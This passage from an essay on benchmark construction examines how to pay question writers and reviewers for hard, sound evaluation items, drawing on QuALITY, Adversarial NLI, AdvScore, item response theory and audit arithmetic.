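$$\mu\,T^{\,G-C}\ \text{ if no check is wrong, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A right answer multiplies the reward by 1/*T*, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged. Someone with confidence *c* in an answer therefore expects answering to multiply the reward by *c*/*T*, which is a gain only if *c* is greater than *T*.

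Shah and Zhou prove that a payment rule must wipe out the whole reward for one mistake if it is to meet two requirements. Workers should do best by answering when their confidence is above *T* and skipping when it is below, and someone who gets every attempted check wrong should earn nothing. Suppose a batch has two checks and the worker gets the first one wrong. If the worker skips the second or gets it wrong too, every attempted answer is wrong, so the payment must be zero. At a confidence of exactly *T*, answering the second check must be worth the same as skipping it, which is zero. A right answer there must therefore also pay zero, so the worker earns nothing whatever happens on the second check.

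People who guess also earn little under this rule. On yes-or-no questions, someone who answers three checks at random earns 10 cents on average. They would average 40 cents under an ordinary rule that adds up rewards for each check and has the same 80-cent maximum.

Slides for *Double or Nothing* report tests that gave each payment rule the same budget. The error rate fell by 75% for recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, 60% for identifying dog breeds and 50% for transcribing text. Workers could decline questions they were unsure of, so these gains don't mean that anyone became better at the task.

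The rule is hard to use with writers because a question that a writer has just invented has no known answer. A buyer could approximate the rule by having experts check a few items from each batch and cancelling the batch's bonus if any of them is flawed. But a careful writer whose items are sound 95% of the time would lose the bonus on 14% of batches with three checks per batch and on 30% with seven. The rule's more useful lesson is about skipping, because a writer who is paid per accepted item, with no penalty for rejections, has reason to submit everything that might be accepted, including questions they doubt.

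### A trial with question writers

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test to one of two groups. Everyone wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages for $2.00 each, which came to about $15 an hour. In the adversarial group, a reading model attempted each question immediately, and the writer earned an extra $1.00 for fooling it. Writers who failed three times could submit the question anyway. Each group produced 2,170 questions.

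Reviewers judged 92.0% of the standard questions valid, and 88.7% of the adversarial ones. The test was lenient, since a question passed if either of two reviewers chose the writer's answer. If both reviewers had guessed at random among four options, 44% of questions would still have passed. Both reviewers agreed with the writer on 68.7% of the standard questions and 62.7% of the adversarial ones.

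In return for that loss, the adversarial questions were much harder for models, including ones the writers hadn't faced. Eight other models averaged 81.6% on the valid standard questions and 67.4% on the valid adversarial ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. Flawed questions don't seem to explain the difference, because on the questions where both reviewers agreed with the writer, the models' accuracy still fell from 85.2% to 70.5%, and people's only from 94.0% to 92.0%.

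The trial can't isolate the effect of the extra dollar, because the adversarial group was also subject to the model-failure filter. The filter alone could explain the whole loss of validity. Suppose 8% of questions are flawed and the model fails 28% of the sound ones, as in the standard group, and that it fails three quarters of the flawed ones, as it would by guessing. By the formula in the previous section, 19% of the questions that fool the model would then be flawed. In the adversarial group, 11.3% of questions were flawed, including questions that never fooled the model. So the trial gives no sign that a modest bonus made writers careless.

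### How QuALITY paid for hard questions

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tied its bonus to the soundness of questions as well as their difficulty. The researchers wanted multiple-choice questions that a reader couldn't answer by skimming, based on stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. They received 169 applications through the freelancing site Upwork, gave 37 applicants a trial task that paid $30 for about two hours, and hired 22. Eleven of the 22 had taught English or literature at school or college.

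A writer received $12.50 for reading a passage and writing ten questions about it. Each question earned a further $1.20 if it passed three tests:

- Most reviewers, reading without a time limit, chose the writer's answer.
- Most of those reviewers judged the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Most of a separate group of five timed readers got it wrong.

The timed readers stood in for the target model. Each read the question and its four options, then had 45 seconds with the article, long enough to search for a keyword but not to follow an argument. Pang and colleagues considered using a real model, but the models of the time did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned nothing from beating one. They also wanted the finished test to be useful for many models, and they thought writers could reason better about what would stump another person than about what would stump a model.

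Timed readers who didn't try would have made every question look hard. To prevent this, the organisers paid $0.20 for each correct answer on top of $2.25 for ten questions, and included one question in each ten that readers could answer with a quick search. Readers got 83.8% of those right, so most of them were trying. They also got better at the job, with their accuracy on the writers' questions rising from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. As a result, a question of the same difficulty became less likely to earn its writer a bonus as the project went on.

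Writers earned an average of 4.2 bonuses per passage, which brought their pay per passage to $17.54. The median passage took about 50 minutes, so they earned $21.05 an hour. The organisers kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%), and half of those were hard by the timed readers' standard. New reviewers with unlimited time agreed with the final answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions they tried and 97.0% of the easy ones. The questions that were hard for timed readers were also harder for models, with the best model scoring 46.7% on the hard questions and 55.4% on the whole test set.

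Each question cost $9.10, including the cost of those the organisers discarded, or about $18 per hard question. Most of the money went on checking. Writing cost $2.10 per question, including Upwork's fees. The timed readers together earned about $1.64 per question. The other reviewers together earned $2.19 for each training question, which three people checked, and $3.66 for each test question, which five people checked.

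The organisers also wanted questions to draw on the entire passage, but they didn't pay for this, and the results were weaker. They told writers about the goal and warned those who fell well behind the others. Even so, reviewers rated the hard questions as needing at least a third of the passage only 26.1% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the easy ones. The bonus went to questions that hurried readers got wrong, and such questions don't have to depend on much of the text. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shortfall in goals that aren't paid for.

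### What an extra minute was worth

Ho and colleagues express a worker's expected gain from producing work of quality *q* as

$$U(q)=p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q)$$

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the worker's cost of reaching quality *q*. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. QuALITY's writers could be fairly sure of the base payment, so more work on a question would increase their expected pay only by raising its chance of a bonus.

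A writer who can start another passage at the average rate of $17.54 per 50 minutes gives up about $0.35 for each extra minute spent on a question. With a $1.20 bonus, an extra minute increases the writer's expected earnings only if it raises the chance of a bonus by at least about 29 percentage points ($0.35 / $1.20).

The bonus rarely justified spending extra time on a question. The average question had a 42% chance of earning one, so even a change that made the bonus certain would add only $0.70 to the writer's expected pay, enough to cover two minutes of work. Rereading part of a long story to rule out a second valid answer could easily take longer. The base payment also rewarded speed. A writer who finished a passage in just under 36 minutes and earned no bonuses would match the average hourly rate, and one who took 30 minutes and earned two bonuses would make $29.80 an hour.

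The calculation is less discouraging if writers can't simply start another passage. The organisers handed out passages in rounds, so a writer who had finished a batch might have had nothing else to do. For someone who values spare time at $10 an hour, an extra minute is worth spending if it adds 14 points. A bonus can also change what people write without taking more of their time. Asking why a character lied may take no longer than asking where she lives, and the answer is much harder to find with a keyword search.

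A buyer can strengthen the incentive without spending more by moving money from base pay to bonuses. In the table, average pay stays at $17.54 a passage, assuming that writers still earn 4.2 bonuses in 50 minutes.

| Base per passage | Bonus per question | Rise in chance needed to justify a minute | Pay with two bonuses | Pay with seven bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | $1.20 | 29 points | $14.90 | $20.90 |
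| $7.46 | $2.40 | 15 points | $12.26 | $24.26 |
| $0.74 | $4.00 | 9 points | $8.74 | $28.74 |

In the last row, extra care earns a writer more than three times as much as it did in QuALITY, but a writer with two bonuses makes only about $10.50 an hour. Some of those writers will have been unlucky, because each bonus depends on how five strangers do in 45 seconds. The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise for writers who have already shown they can do the work.

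Researchers seldom explain how they arrive at such figures. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Forty-seven described both a base payment and a bonus, and researchers most often set base pay by rule of thumb, without giving a reason.

### What else kept quality up

Most of QuALITY's writers didn't rush, even though the bonus gave them little reason to spend long on a question. This was probably because the organisers chose writers carefully and responded to their complaints about the material. Writers could skip passages that were boring, badly formatted or too technical, and the organisers dropped transcripts of telephone conversations after writers said it was too difficult to make hard questions from them.

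After each of three rounds, writers received detailed feedback on how both sets of readers had done on their questions, how much of the passage people thought each question needed, and which wrong option was the most tempting. The feedback showed them what a hard, clear question looked like. A writer who is already trying but doesn't know what is going wrong can't learn that from a bonus.

Writers could also lose future work. The organisers dropped anyone who earned bonuses on fewer than 40% of their questions and also had fewer than 75% pass the two tests of soundness, so a writer whose questions were sound but too easy could stay. This was sensible because the average writer earned bonuses on just over 40% of their questions, and a rule based on bonuses alone would have removed many competent people. The organisers dropped two writers for falling below both thresholds and two more for missing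 deadlines by a wide margin. Another two chose to leave.

For the first group of writers, the rounds averaged 6, 14 and 30 passages. A writer excluded after the first round would miss 44 passages, worth about $770 at the average rate, while the bonuses available in that round totaled $72. If the writer could spend those hours on other work at $15 an hour, the net loss would be about $220, still three times the maximum bonus. Buyers can also pay writers a bonus for qualifying for the next round. In the trial of training and feedback in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), these bonuses were $5, $7 and $10 as the rounds progressed.

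The prospect of more work gave writers no incentive in the final round, which was also the largest. Every QuALITY writer had the same bonus, feedback and exclusion rule, so it's impossible to tell from the project how much each of these measures contributed. Judging by the arithmetic, the bonus probably had less effect than its prominence in the design implies.

### Paying for persuasion

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), including some of the same researchers, later tested whether opposing arguments help people choose between a right and a wrong answer. They hired writers to rebut existing arguments about questions from QuALITY, with each rebuttal defending one of the two answers. Writers received $18 per passage plus bonuses. Those defending the right answer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose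 it, while those defending the wrong answer earned $0.75 for each judge who chose it or declined to choose. Bonuses averaged $7.20 per passage, and writers made just over $20 an hour after fees.

The rates differ because defending a wrong answer is harder. They give the two sides equal expected pay if judges choose the right answer 79% of the time. In the main experiment, judges who had read both rounds of arguments chose correctly about 72% of the time when the rules only mildly encouraged them to abstain, so the rates were roughly fair but slightly favored the side defending the wrong answer.

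The rates rewarded extra effort much less evenly. Three judges saw each question, and a writer made about $0.42 a minute before fees. Another minute on an argument for a wrong answer paid only if it raised the chance of success with each judge by at least 19 percentage points. For a right answer, the threshold was 70 points, so polishing almost never paid. But when the researchers rated a sample of the rebuttals out of ten, those for right answers averaged 7.9 and those for wrong answers 7.1. Rebuttals for right answers probably scored higher because true arguments are easier to make, but the writers evidently kept trying even when they had little financial reason to.

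Paying almost four times as much for a wrong answer was safe here because QuALITY's reviewers had already settled which answer was right, and the task told each writer which argument to attack. If writers had also supplied the answer key, the same rates would have rewarded them for marking a wrong answer as correct. A benchmark builder could also pay writers for tempting wrong options in multiple-choice questions, with a payment for each person or model that chooses one, as long as someone else confirms the key first.

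### Commissions and bounties for long tasks

These schemes pay for questions that take minutes to write, but some evaluation tasks take days. Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and the UK AI Security Institute have offered bounties for agent tasks. Few people can afford to lose a week's pay to a rejection, so for work on this scale it matters a lot whether the buyer pays in stages or judges the task only when it is finished.

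Suppose an agent task takes 20 hours: one to outline the idea, four to write a full specification and 15 to build and test it. Suppose also that only a quarter of the tasks people start are good enough to use. If the buyer judges only finished tasks, writers work an average of 80 hours for each one accepted. To earn an average of $90 an hour, they need a bounty of $7,200 per accepted task.

Now suppose the buyer reviews each stage, approving 40% of outlines, 75% of the specifications that follow and 83% of the finished tasks. About a quarter of the outlines still become accepted tasks, but each accepted task now takes only about 28 hours of writers' time, because most rejected attempts end after the first hour. The buyer can pay $90 an hour for every stage, including rejected work, and spend about $2,560 per accepted task. Reviewing the extra outlines and specifications would have to cost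 more than $4,600 per accepted task to cancel the saving.

Staged payment helps only with faults that show up early. A reviewer can tell from an outline that a task is dull or duplicates an existing one. But nobody may notice that a grader marks valid solutions wrong until somebody has built the task and solved it, so the buyer should withhold enough of the fee to pay for repairs.

A new model may also be released while the writer is still building a task. If the task has to defeat the best model available on the day of delivery, the writer can follow the specification fully and still go unpaid because of a release they could not foresee. The buyer is better placed to carry that risk, since it can spread it over many tasks and may know which models are coming. The simplest way for the buyer to take on the risk is to name the exact version of the target model in the agreement and pay for a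 sound task that defeats it, even if newer models have since been released.

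## Deciding what counts as a hard item

A contract that names the target model also has to define what counts as defeating it. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can solve an item on one run and miss it on the next. The buyer has to decide how many times to run each item, which models to run it on, and whether to count people's answers as well. Writers can exploit each of these choices in a different way.

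### Retrying until the model fails

The cheapest test of difficulty is to run one model on an item once. Suppose the model solves an item 90% of the time, and a writer submits ten near-identical versions, changing a name or a number each time. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each version takes a minute and a failure pays $200, the writer needs ten minutes on average to earn $200 for an item the model usually solves.

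Requiring three failures in three samples cuts the chance to 0.1% per submission. The writer would need 1,000 versions on average and, at a minute each, would earn about $12 an hour. But the stricter rule also rejects hard items. If the model solves an item only 20% of the time, it gets at least one of three samples right almost half the time. Requiring four failures in five samples lowers the chance further and rejects fewer hard items.

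| Failures required | Solved 90% of the time: passes on one submission | Solved 90%: passes within ten | Solved 50%: passes within ten | Solved 20%: passes on one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 74% | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 87% | 74% |

Neither of the stricter rules prevents writers from retrying with items of middling difficulty. A buyer can limit the number of attempts. A better solution is to let writers try the model as often as they like and base their pay on a fresh set of samples, run once after they have finished, so that they earn nothing from an earlier lucky run.

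The table's figures assume the ten versions are independent draws, but rewording an item also changes how hard it is. If a writer finds an odd phrasing that makes the model fail 80% of the time, new samples will show the failure too. The buyer can test for this by having someone restate the item in plain words and running it again. If the model then solves it, the difficulty came from the phrasing.

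Writers can also exploit the rule for marking answers. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a web platform where people write examples against a live model. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan describe writing 100 questions for it. The platform marked the model's answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the writer's, so it sometimes accepted wrong answers, such as the wrong closing time for a walkway. The writers noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for things like the "full location" of a TV show's plot. A model can identify where a show takes place and still fail a question like that. Over four sessions where one of them worked alone, the success rate rose from zero to 61%.

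### Panels and hidden models

A panel of models gives some protection against the quirks of any one model. If four models each solve an item 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will fail together only 0.01% of the time. But models trained on similar text often fail on the same phrasing, so the real figure could be as high as 10%. A panel also doesn't protect against a wrong answer key.

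How the buyer combines the results matters as much as the size of the panel. If one failure among the four is enough, the panel is easier to beat than a single model, because an item that each model solves 90% of the time counts as hard on 34% of submissions, compared with 10% for one model. From its second round, *Adversarial NLI* picked a model at random for each attempt from a set of similar models, to make the weaknesses of any one model harder to exploit. A writer can still benefit from retrying, because if one model in five always misses a certain kind of item, ten attempts have an 89% chance of reaching that model. Running every member of the panel on every item means that retrying no longer gives the writer a new chance of drawing the weak model.

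Another option is to score items on a stronger model that writers can't access. They can't retry items against it themselves, but if the buyer reports each result immediately, they can submit variants and learn almost as much. Reporting results in batches slows this down. Writers also have to trust the buyer's report of a test they can't run. A reasonable compromise is to base the ordinary payment on a named model that writers can use, and add a bonus for items that the hidden model also gets wrong.

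Whether an item that defeats a weak model also defeats a stronger one depends on the item. A 2023 contest gave question writers live feedback from small models and tested the questions on ChatGPT only after the writers had finished. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) reports that ChatGPT missed 66% of the questions and a Wikipedia search system missed 97%. About two thirds of the questions that defeated the search system also defeated ChatGPT. Some of those questions were too vague for anyone to answer, so the real proportion was probably lower. ChatGPT also wasn't a properly held-out model, because it was public and the organisers knew that writers were using it.

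### What earlier projects found about one model's quirks

Most of the direct evidence on items that fit one model's quirks dates from 2019 to 2021, when models were far weaker than today's, so the exact figures are out of date.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, the target model got 10% of the finished questions right, while the same design trained from a different random starting point got 27%. That suggests that some of the questions exploited accidents of one training run. Another explanation the researchers offer is that they used part of the new data to choose the best version of every model except the target. Either way, most of the difficulty was general, since the other models that used both pictures and text scored between 25% and 34%, while people scored 91%.

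*Adversarial NLI* shows how writing questions to fool one model can distort a ranking. Its second-round target, a set of RoBERTa models, scored 19% on the questions aimed at it. BERT, an older and weaker model, scored 33% after training on much the same data. In the third round the scores were 20% and 33%. Random guessing would also have scored 33%, which would have ranked it above RoBERTa. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* also found, in small-scale experiments, that such items lower the target model's score disproportionately. Benchmark builders comparing models should therefore leave the target out of the ranking, or at least mark its score.

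As the target model in *Adversarial NLI* got stronger, the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second. The share of apparent failures that checkers confirmed fell from 62% in the first round to 49% in the second and third, which is what one would expect if filtering concentrates flawed items.

A buyer can make writers look for new weaknesses by updating the model they are trying to fool. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of collection with three groups of writers. One group had no model, one worked against a fixed model, and one worked against a model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far. Writers earned a bonus only if an example fooled the model and other workers confirmed its label. The fixed model stayed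 about equally easy to fool, while the updated one became harder to fool and led writers to produce more varied examples.

Each group wrote 11,000 examples. Checkers accepted 70% of those written without a model, 65% of those written against the fixed model and 63% of those written against the updated one. So even a bonus that required confirmation didn't fully offset the drop in acceptance from writing against a model.

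The researchers then trained new models on each group's examples and tested them on questions written by experts. When the new model was the same type that the writers had worked against, training on the updated-target examples led to 26% fewer errors than training on the examples written without a model. When it was a different type, the reduction was 16%.

A laboratory can't retrain its best model every week just for its contractors, but it can get some of the same effect by announcing that it has enough examples of a given weakness and will no longer pay for more.

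### A randomised trial

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested how trying to fool a model changes what people write. Of the 984 Mechanical Turk workers in the trial, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to try to fool the model BERT, try to fool the model ELECTRA, or write without a model. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about the passage and highlighted the answers in the text. Writers received $0.75 per passage, and those in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

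Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. Kaushik and colleagues don't give a fooling rate, but the number of fooling questions they kept implies that writers fooled BERT about 27% of the time and ELECTRA about 35%. ELECTRA was slightly better than BERT at ordinary questions, so a model's score on those questions isn't always a good guide to how hard it is to fool. At these rates, the average bonus was 20 to 26 cents per passage.

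Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions to see whether they were answerable and had the right answer. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions failed, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work. The bonus didn't depend on the check. The paper doesn't compare failure rates between the groups, so it's unclear whether the reward led to more flawed questions.

One experiment shows how the questions differed. Researchers trained three models on equal numbers of questions from different sources and tested them on other datasets. Training on adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial questions. For example, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT answered 21.9% of an earlier adversarial set exactly right, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions.

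On 12 other datasets, however, training on adversarial questions usually gave worse results. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions, and by more than ten percentage points on six of those. On a set of biomedical questions, the model trained on ordinary questions scored 35.1% and the one trained on adversarial questions scored 23.5%. The main exception was DROP, which requires arithmetic and was itself written adversarially.

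A random sample of the adversarial writers' questions usually made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model. The questions that fooled the model were probably less varied, and some were bad. One asked "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which is two questions, although the answer had to be a single highlighted phrase.

The wording of the questions shows where this narrowing came from. In samples of 1,130 questions each, the number beginning with "when" was 148 for questions written without a model, 103 for questions written to fool BERT, and 50 for questions that did fool it. BERT was good at dates, so writers asked about them less often, and the filter then removed many of the date questions they did write. Each effect accounts for about half of the drop.

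These results are about training data, and a question can be a good test without being good training material. But they suggest that a set of questions that beat one model is a poor sample of what people ordinarily ask. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers existing questions to edit until the model fails, which should keep the topics closer to the original mix. A buyer can also set quotas by topic or question type.

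### Item response theory

A count of failures treats all test-takers alike. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many educational tests, also takes account of who failed. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Each item also has a discrimination, *a*, which measures how quickly that chance rises with ability. In the usual two-parameter version,

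$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If an item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of getting it right, and one who is one unit below has a 12% chance. If *a* is 0.2, those chances are 55% and 45%, so the answer is very weak evidence of the test-taker's ability. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by searching for the values that make everyone's recorded right and wrong answers most likely.

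*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the advantage of discrimination over a simple success rate with the question "What is a capital of Georgia?" The answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, so many people will be marked wrong, just as they will on a hard question about who founded Tbilisi. But people who do well on the rest of the test will tend to do better on the history question, while results on the ambiguous one depend on luck. The history question therefore has high discrimination, and the ambiguous one has a value near zero. If the best test-takers get an item wrong more often than the worst, its discrimination is negative and the answer key may well be wrong.

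The main obstacle to measuring an item's difficulty with AI models is the small number of test-takers. If half of 20 models solve an item, the standard error of that success rate is 11 percentage points, compared with about one point for 2,000 students. Models from the same developer also tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 models provide less information than 20 unrelated test-takers would. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human tests.

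Even so, the method can help a buyer decide what to order. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to safety prompts, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discrimination varied about tenfold among items within each of eight benchmarks. A buyer who pays the same for every hard prompt therefore pays as much for uninformative ones as for the best. With so few models, though, basing the bonus for a single item on its estimated discrimination would be risky, and averages over a batch are more reliable.

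### AdvScore

Sung and colleagues use item response theory to reward questions that people can answer and models can't. Their measure, AdvScore, is

$$\text{AdvScore}=\frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

Here *μ* is the chance that a typical skilled person gets the question right minus the chance that a typical skilled model does, where "skilled" means above average for the group. *δ* measures how much the chance of a correct answer varies among the best human answerers, and is meant to penalise ambiguity. *κ*, which rewards discrimination, equals 1 − *e*⁻ᵃ.

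Suppose a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, skilled people have ability 1 and skilled models have ability −0.5. The people have an 88% chance of getting it right and the models 27%, so *μ* is 0.61. If *δ* is zero, the score is 0.61 × 1.86, or about 1.14. If skilled models later reach an ability of 1.5, their chance rises to 95% and the score falls to −0.13, although the question hasn't changed.

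The main attraction for a buyer is that writers no longer profit from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, skilled people are marked wrong too, so *μ* is close to zero and the writer earns almost nothing.

The penalty for ambiguity is weak. The largest possible *δ* is 0.5, so even complete disagreement among experts reduces the score by only a third. The formula also takes experts' chances from the fitted curve, which is almost flat when a question is so ambiguous that its discrimination is near zero. Every expert then has about the same chance, so *δ* is tiny. Such questions still score badly because *μ* is also near zero.

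A bigger problem is that AdvScore assigns each person or model a single ability for the whole set. If skilled models have a higher ability than skilled people, the formula gives them a better chance on every question, even one that people answered correctly more often. In one of the datasets Sung and colleagues examined, 45% of people but only 17% of models knew the founding year of the university where plutonium was discovered, yet the question scored −0.37. They see this as evidence that raw success rates can mislead, but the raw rates seem more useful for deciding whether to pay for that question. AdvScore is better suited to comparing whole sets.

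### The writing contest

The researchers used AdvScore to rank writers in a spring 2023 contest, with prizes of $500, $250 and $100 for the best sets of questions. Sung and colleagues report that five experienced trivia writers submitted 399 questions, though the earlier paper on the contest counts 12 writing teams. As the writers typed, a screen showed several small models' answers and highlighted the words that most affected those answers. An editor then removed or repaired weak questions, and eight teams of trivia experts competed against models to answer the rest. The players' objections led to further cuts, which left 182 questions.

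Writers couldn't see their AdvScore while they worked, because the organisers could calculate it only after people had answered. This made it hard for writers to retry until they got a good score, but it also kept them from learning from the score until the contest was over.

AdvScore removes two obvious loopholes in another scoring rule that the earlier paper describes. That rule rewarded the absolute difference between a question's difficulty for people and for machines, so a question that only machines could answer counted as much as one that only people could. It also multiplied the average quality of a writer's set by the number of questions, which gave writers with above-average sets a reason to pad them.

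In the earlier paper, every machine failed on 163 of the 184 edited questions. Every human team also failed on 73 of those, and at least one team answered the other 90. A buyer paying only for model failure would have paid for all 163, while one who also required a human success would have paid for 90. Some of the 73 were probably sound but very hard, so the stricter rule would reject some good questions along with the bad ones.

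Trivia experts also wrote acceptable questions more often than college students did (57% versus 38%). One rejected question asked about a film featuring one of the "most popular" icons in video games, but which icons are most popular is a matter of opinion. Checking whether the models failed didn't separate such questions from good ones.

### When models outperform most people

AdvScore stops working as a basis for rewards once models are better than people at the subject. Two of the four datasets that Sung and colleagues studied had negative scores from 2022 onwards. On most exam-style questions in 2026, few people can beat the leading models, so a buyer who required a positive score would pay for almost no items.

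People can still be the standard in some areas, such as everyday picture puzzles that a model occasionally gets wrong and long professional tasks like Surge AI's tax work, where the best model passes about one time in ten. For a fair comparison on long tasks, the buyer should give the professional the same files and tools as the model and a realistic amount of time. With a 45-second limit like the one for QuALITY's timed readers, the buyer would learn little about whether an accountant can do a tax return.

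Elsewhere, human answers can still show whether an item is answerable and whether it tests the intended skill, even if people don't outscore the model. If specialists working independently reach the keyed answer, that is good evidence that the item is sound. If they do much better than educated people from other fields, the item probably depends on expertise in the field rather than a trick of wording.

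AI models aren't yet a reliable substitute for this second comparison. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading questions whose discrimination was already known from people's answers. The models didn't reliably predict that discrimination. When they were asked to answer as students of different abilities, their answers didn't reproduce the differences between real students.

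Comparing ten specialists with ten outsiders on a single item costs $1,800 if each person works for an hour at $90. A buyer can instead spread the same 20 answers over ten items from one writer, with one specialist and one outsider attempting each, for $180 per item. If the specialists get eight right and the outsiders three, the writer's batch is probably testing what it should, but the buyer can't tell from this which items are weak.

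## Paying for correct answers: reviewers, known-answer checks and audits

A qualified reviewer has to check each item to find the weak ones. In the safest procedure, the reviewer first answers the question without seeing the answer key, then reads the key and the writer's solution. If the two answers differ, the reviewer either finds a mistake in their own work or explains what is wrong with the key. Finally, the reviewer judges whether the question was clear, since by then they know whether they read it the way the writer meant it. If the reviewer and the writer still disagree, an adjudicator, usually a more senior expert, decides.

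Answering before seeing the key makes it harder for a reviewer to go along with a plausible solution. On the noble gas question in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the reviewer will probably write "radon" and then have to explain why the key differs.

A buyer learns much more when the reviewer's answer matches the key than when it doesn't. In the earlier example, 34% of the items that stumped the weaker model were flawed. Suppose a reviewer working unaided gets 70% of the sound items right and agrees with the key on only 3% of the flawed ones. If the answers match, the chance that the item is flawed falls to about 2%. If they don't, it rises only to 62%, because the reviewer also gets many hard questions wrong. Disagreements therefore need an adjudicator, since a buyer who threw out every mismatch would lose 30% of the sound items, probably including most of the hardest.

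Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had a five-minute limit and a lighter task. According to the instructions reproduced by Phan and colleagues, they only had to judge whether the answer made sense as a possible response. But they could mark a question "unsure" if they doubted the answer, which is better than making them either approve or reject it. The organisers chose the second-round reviewers from those who had given the most thorough feedback in the first round.

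It helps to make reviewers name the fault they find. Zhai and colleagues sorted faults into 19 kinds, with five in the question, ten in the solution and four in the answer. Their repair teams fixed the question, then the solution, then the answer, and abandoned an item if repairing it would have changed what it tested.

### Fees per review and rewards per error

Reviewers paid a flat fee per item have a strong incentive to approve. A full check of a hard item might take two hours, so a fair fee at $90 an hour is $180. A reviewer who glances at the solution and approves it in five minutes earns the same $180, or $2,160 an hour. Rejecting the item unread would be just as quick, but the reviewer would have to give reasons and may end up arguing with the writer.

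Paying for each error found creates the opposite problem, because reviewers can earn more by inventing objections than by checking carefully. Almost any hard question has a word that a reviewer can call ambiguous. Suppose the buyer pays $100 for every objection the adjudicator upholds, and the adjudicator mistakenly upholds 15% of invented ones. A reviewer who invents six objections an hour makes $90 on average. If 34% of items are flawed, a careful reviewer who spends two hours on each item and catches 80% of the flaws makes about $14 an hour.

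The buyer can stop invented objections cheaply by deducting $18 for each one the adjudicator rejects. Inventing objections then loses money on average, while a reviewer with a real doubt still gains by raising it if the chance of success is above about 15%. But the deduction doesn't raise the careful reviewer's earnings of $14 an hour, which fall further as the writers improve. So reviewers need a fee that covers their time, and the buyer needs some other way to make sure they spend that time on the review.

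### When care pays

Audits, or spot checks, are the usual answer, and the same arithmetic applies to writers and reviewers. Suppose a writer receives *w* for an item, and working carefully takes extra time and effort worth *c* to the writer. The buyer audits a share *a* of all items. An audit rejects a careless item with probability *d* and mistakenly rejects a careful one with probability *e*. If an item is rejected, the writer loses the payment and future work worth *F*.

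A careful writer can expect *w* − *ae*(*w* + *F*) − *c*, and a careless one *w* − *ad*(*w* + *F*). Care pays when

$$a\,(d-e)\,(w+F)\ \ge\ c$$

Suppose *w* = $100, *c* = $60, *d* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.1. If the writer has no future work to lose, the left side is $60 × *a*, so the buyer must audit every item. If *F* = $500, the left side is $360 × *a*, and auditing one item in six is enough. If each audit costs $180, the prospect of future work reduces the average cost of auditing from $180 per item to $30.

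Raising the payment is a poor substitute. With *F* = 0, doubling *w* to $200 halves the number of audits needed, which saves the buyer $90 per item but adds $100 to the payment.

*F* includes only what the writer would earn above what other available work pays, so it is small when contracts are short. If each item leaves the writer $30 better off than the next best job, *F* reaches $500 after about 17 more items.

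| Items left after this one | Future work at stake | Share of items to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $510 | 16% |
| 5 | $150 | 40% |
| 1 | $30 | 77% |
| 0 | $0 | 100% |

A buyer who hires a new group of writers for each two-week project therefore has to audit far more than one who keeps the same people for a year. The writers also have to believe that more work is coming, and they are unlikely to believe vague promises from a company that often closes projects without notice.

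### Reviewers who reject sound items

Mistaken rejections weaken the incentive because only the gap between *d* and *e* counts. The organisers' recheck of biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough idea of *e*. It found disagreement rates of 18% after discussion and 25% when a single dissent was enough. If the 18% were the questions with real faults, rejecting on a single dissent would have removed seven of every 82 sound questions, or 8.5%. The true rate could be lower, because the original writers took part in the discussion and may have talked reviewers out of some valid objections.

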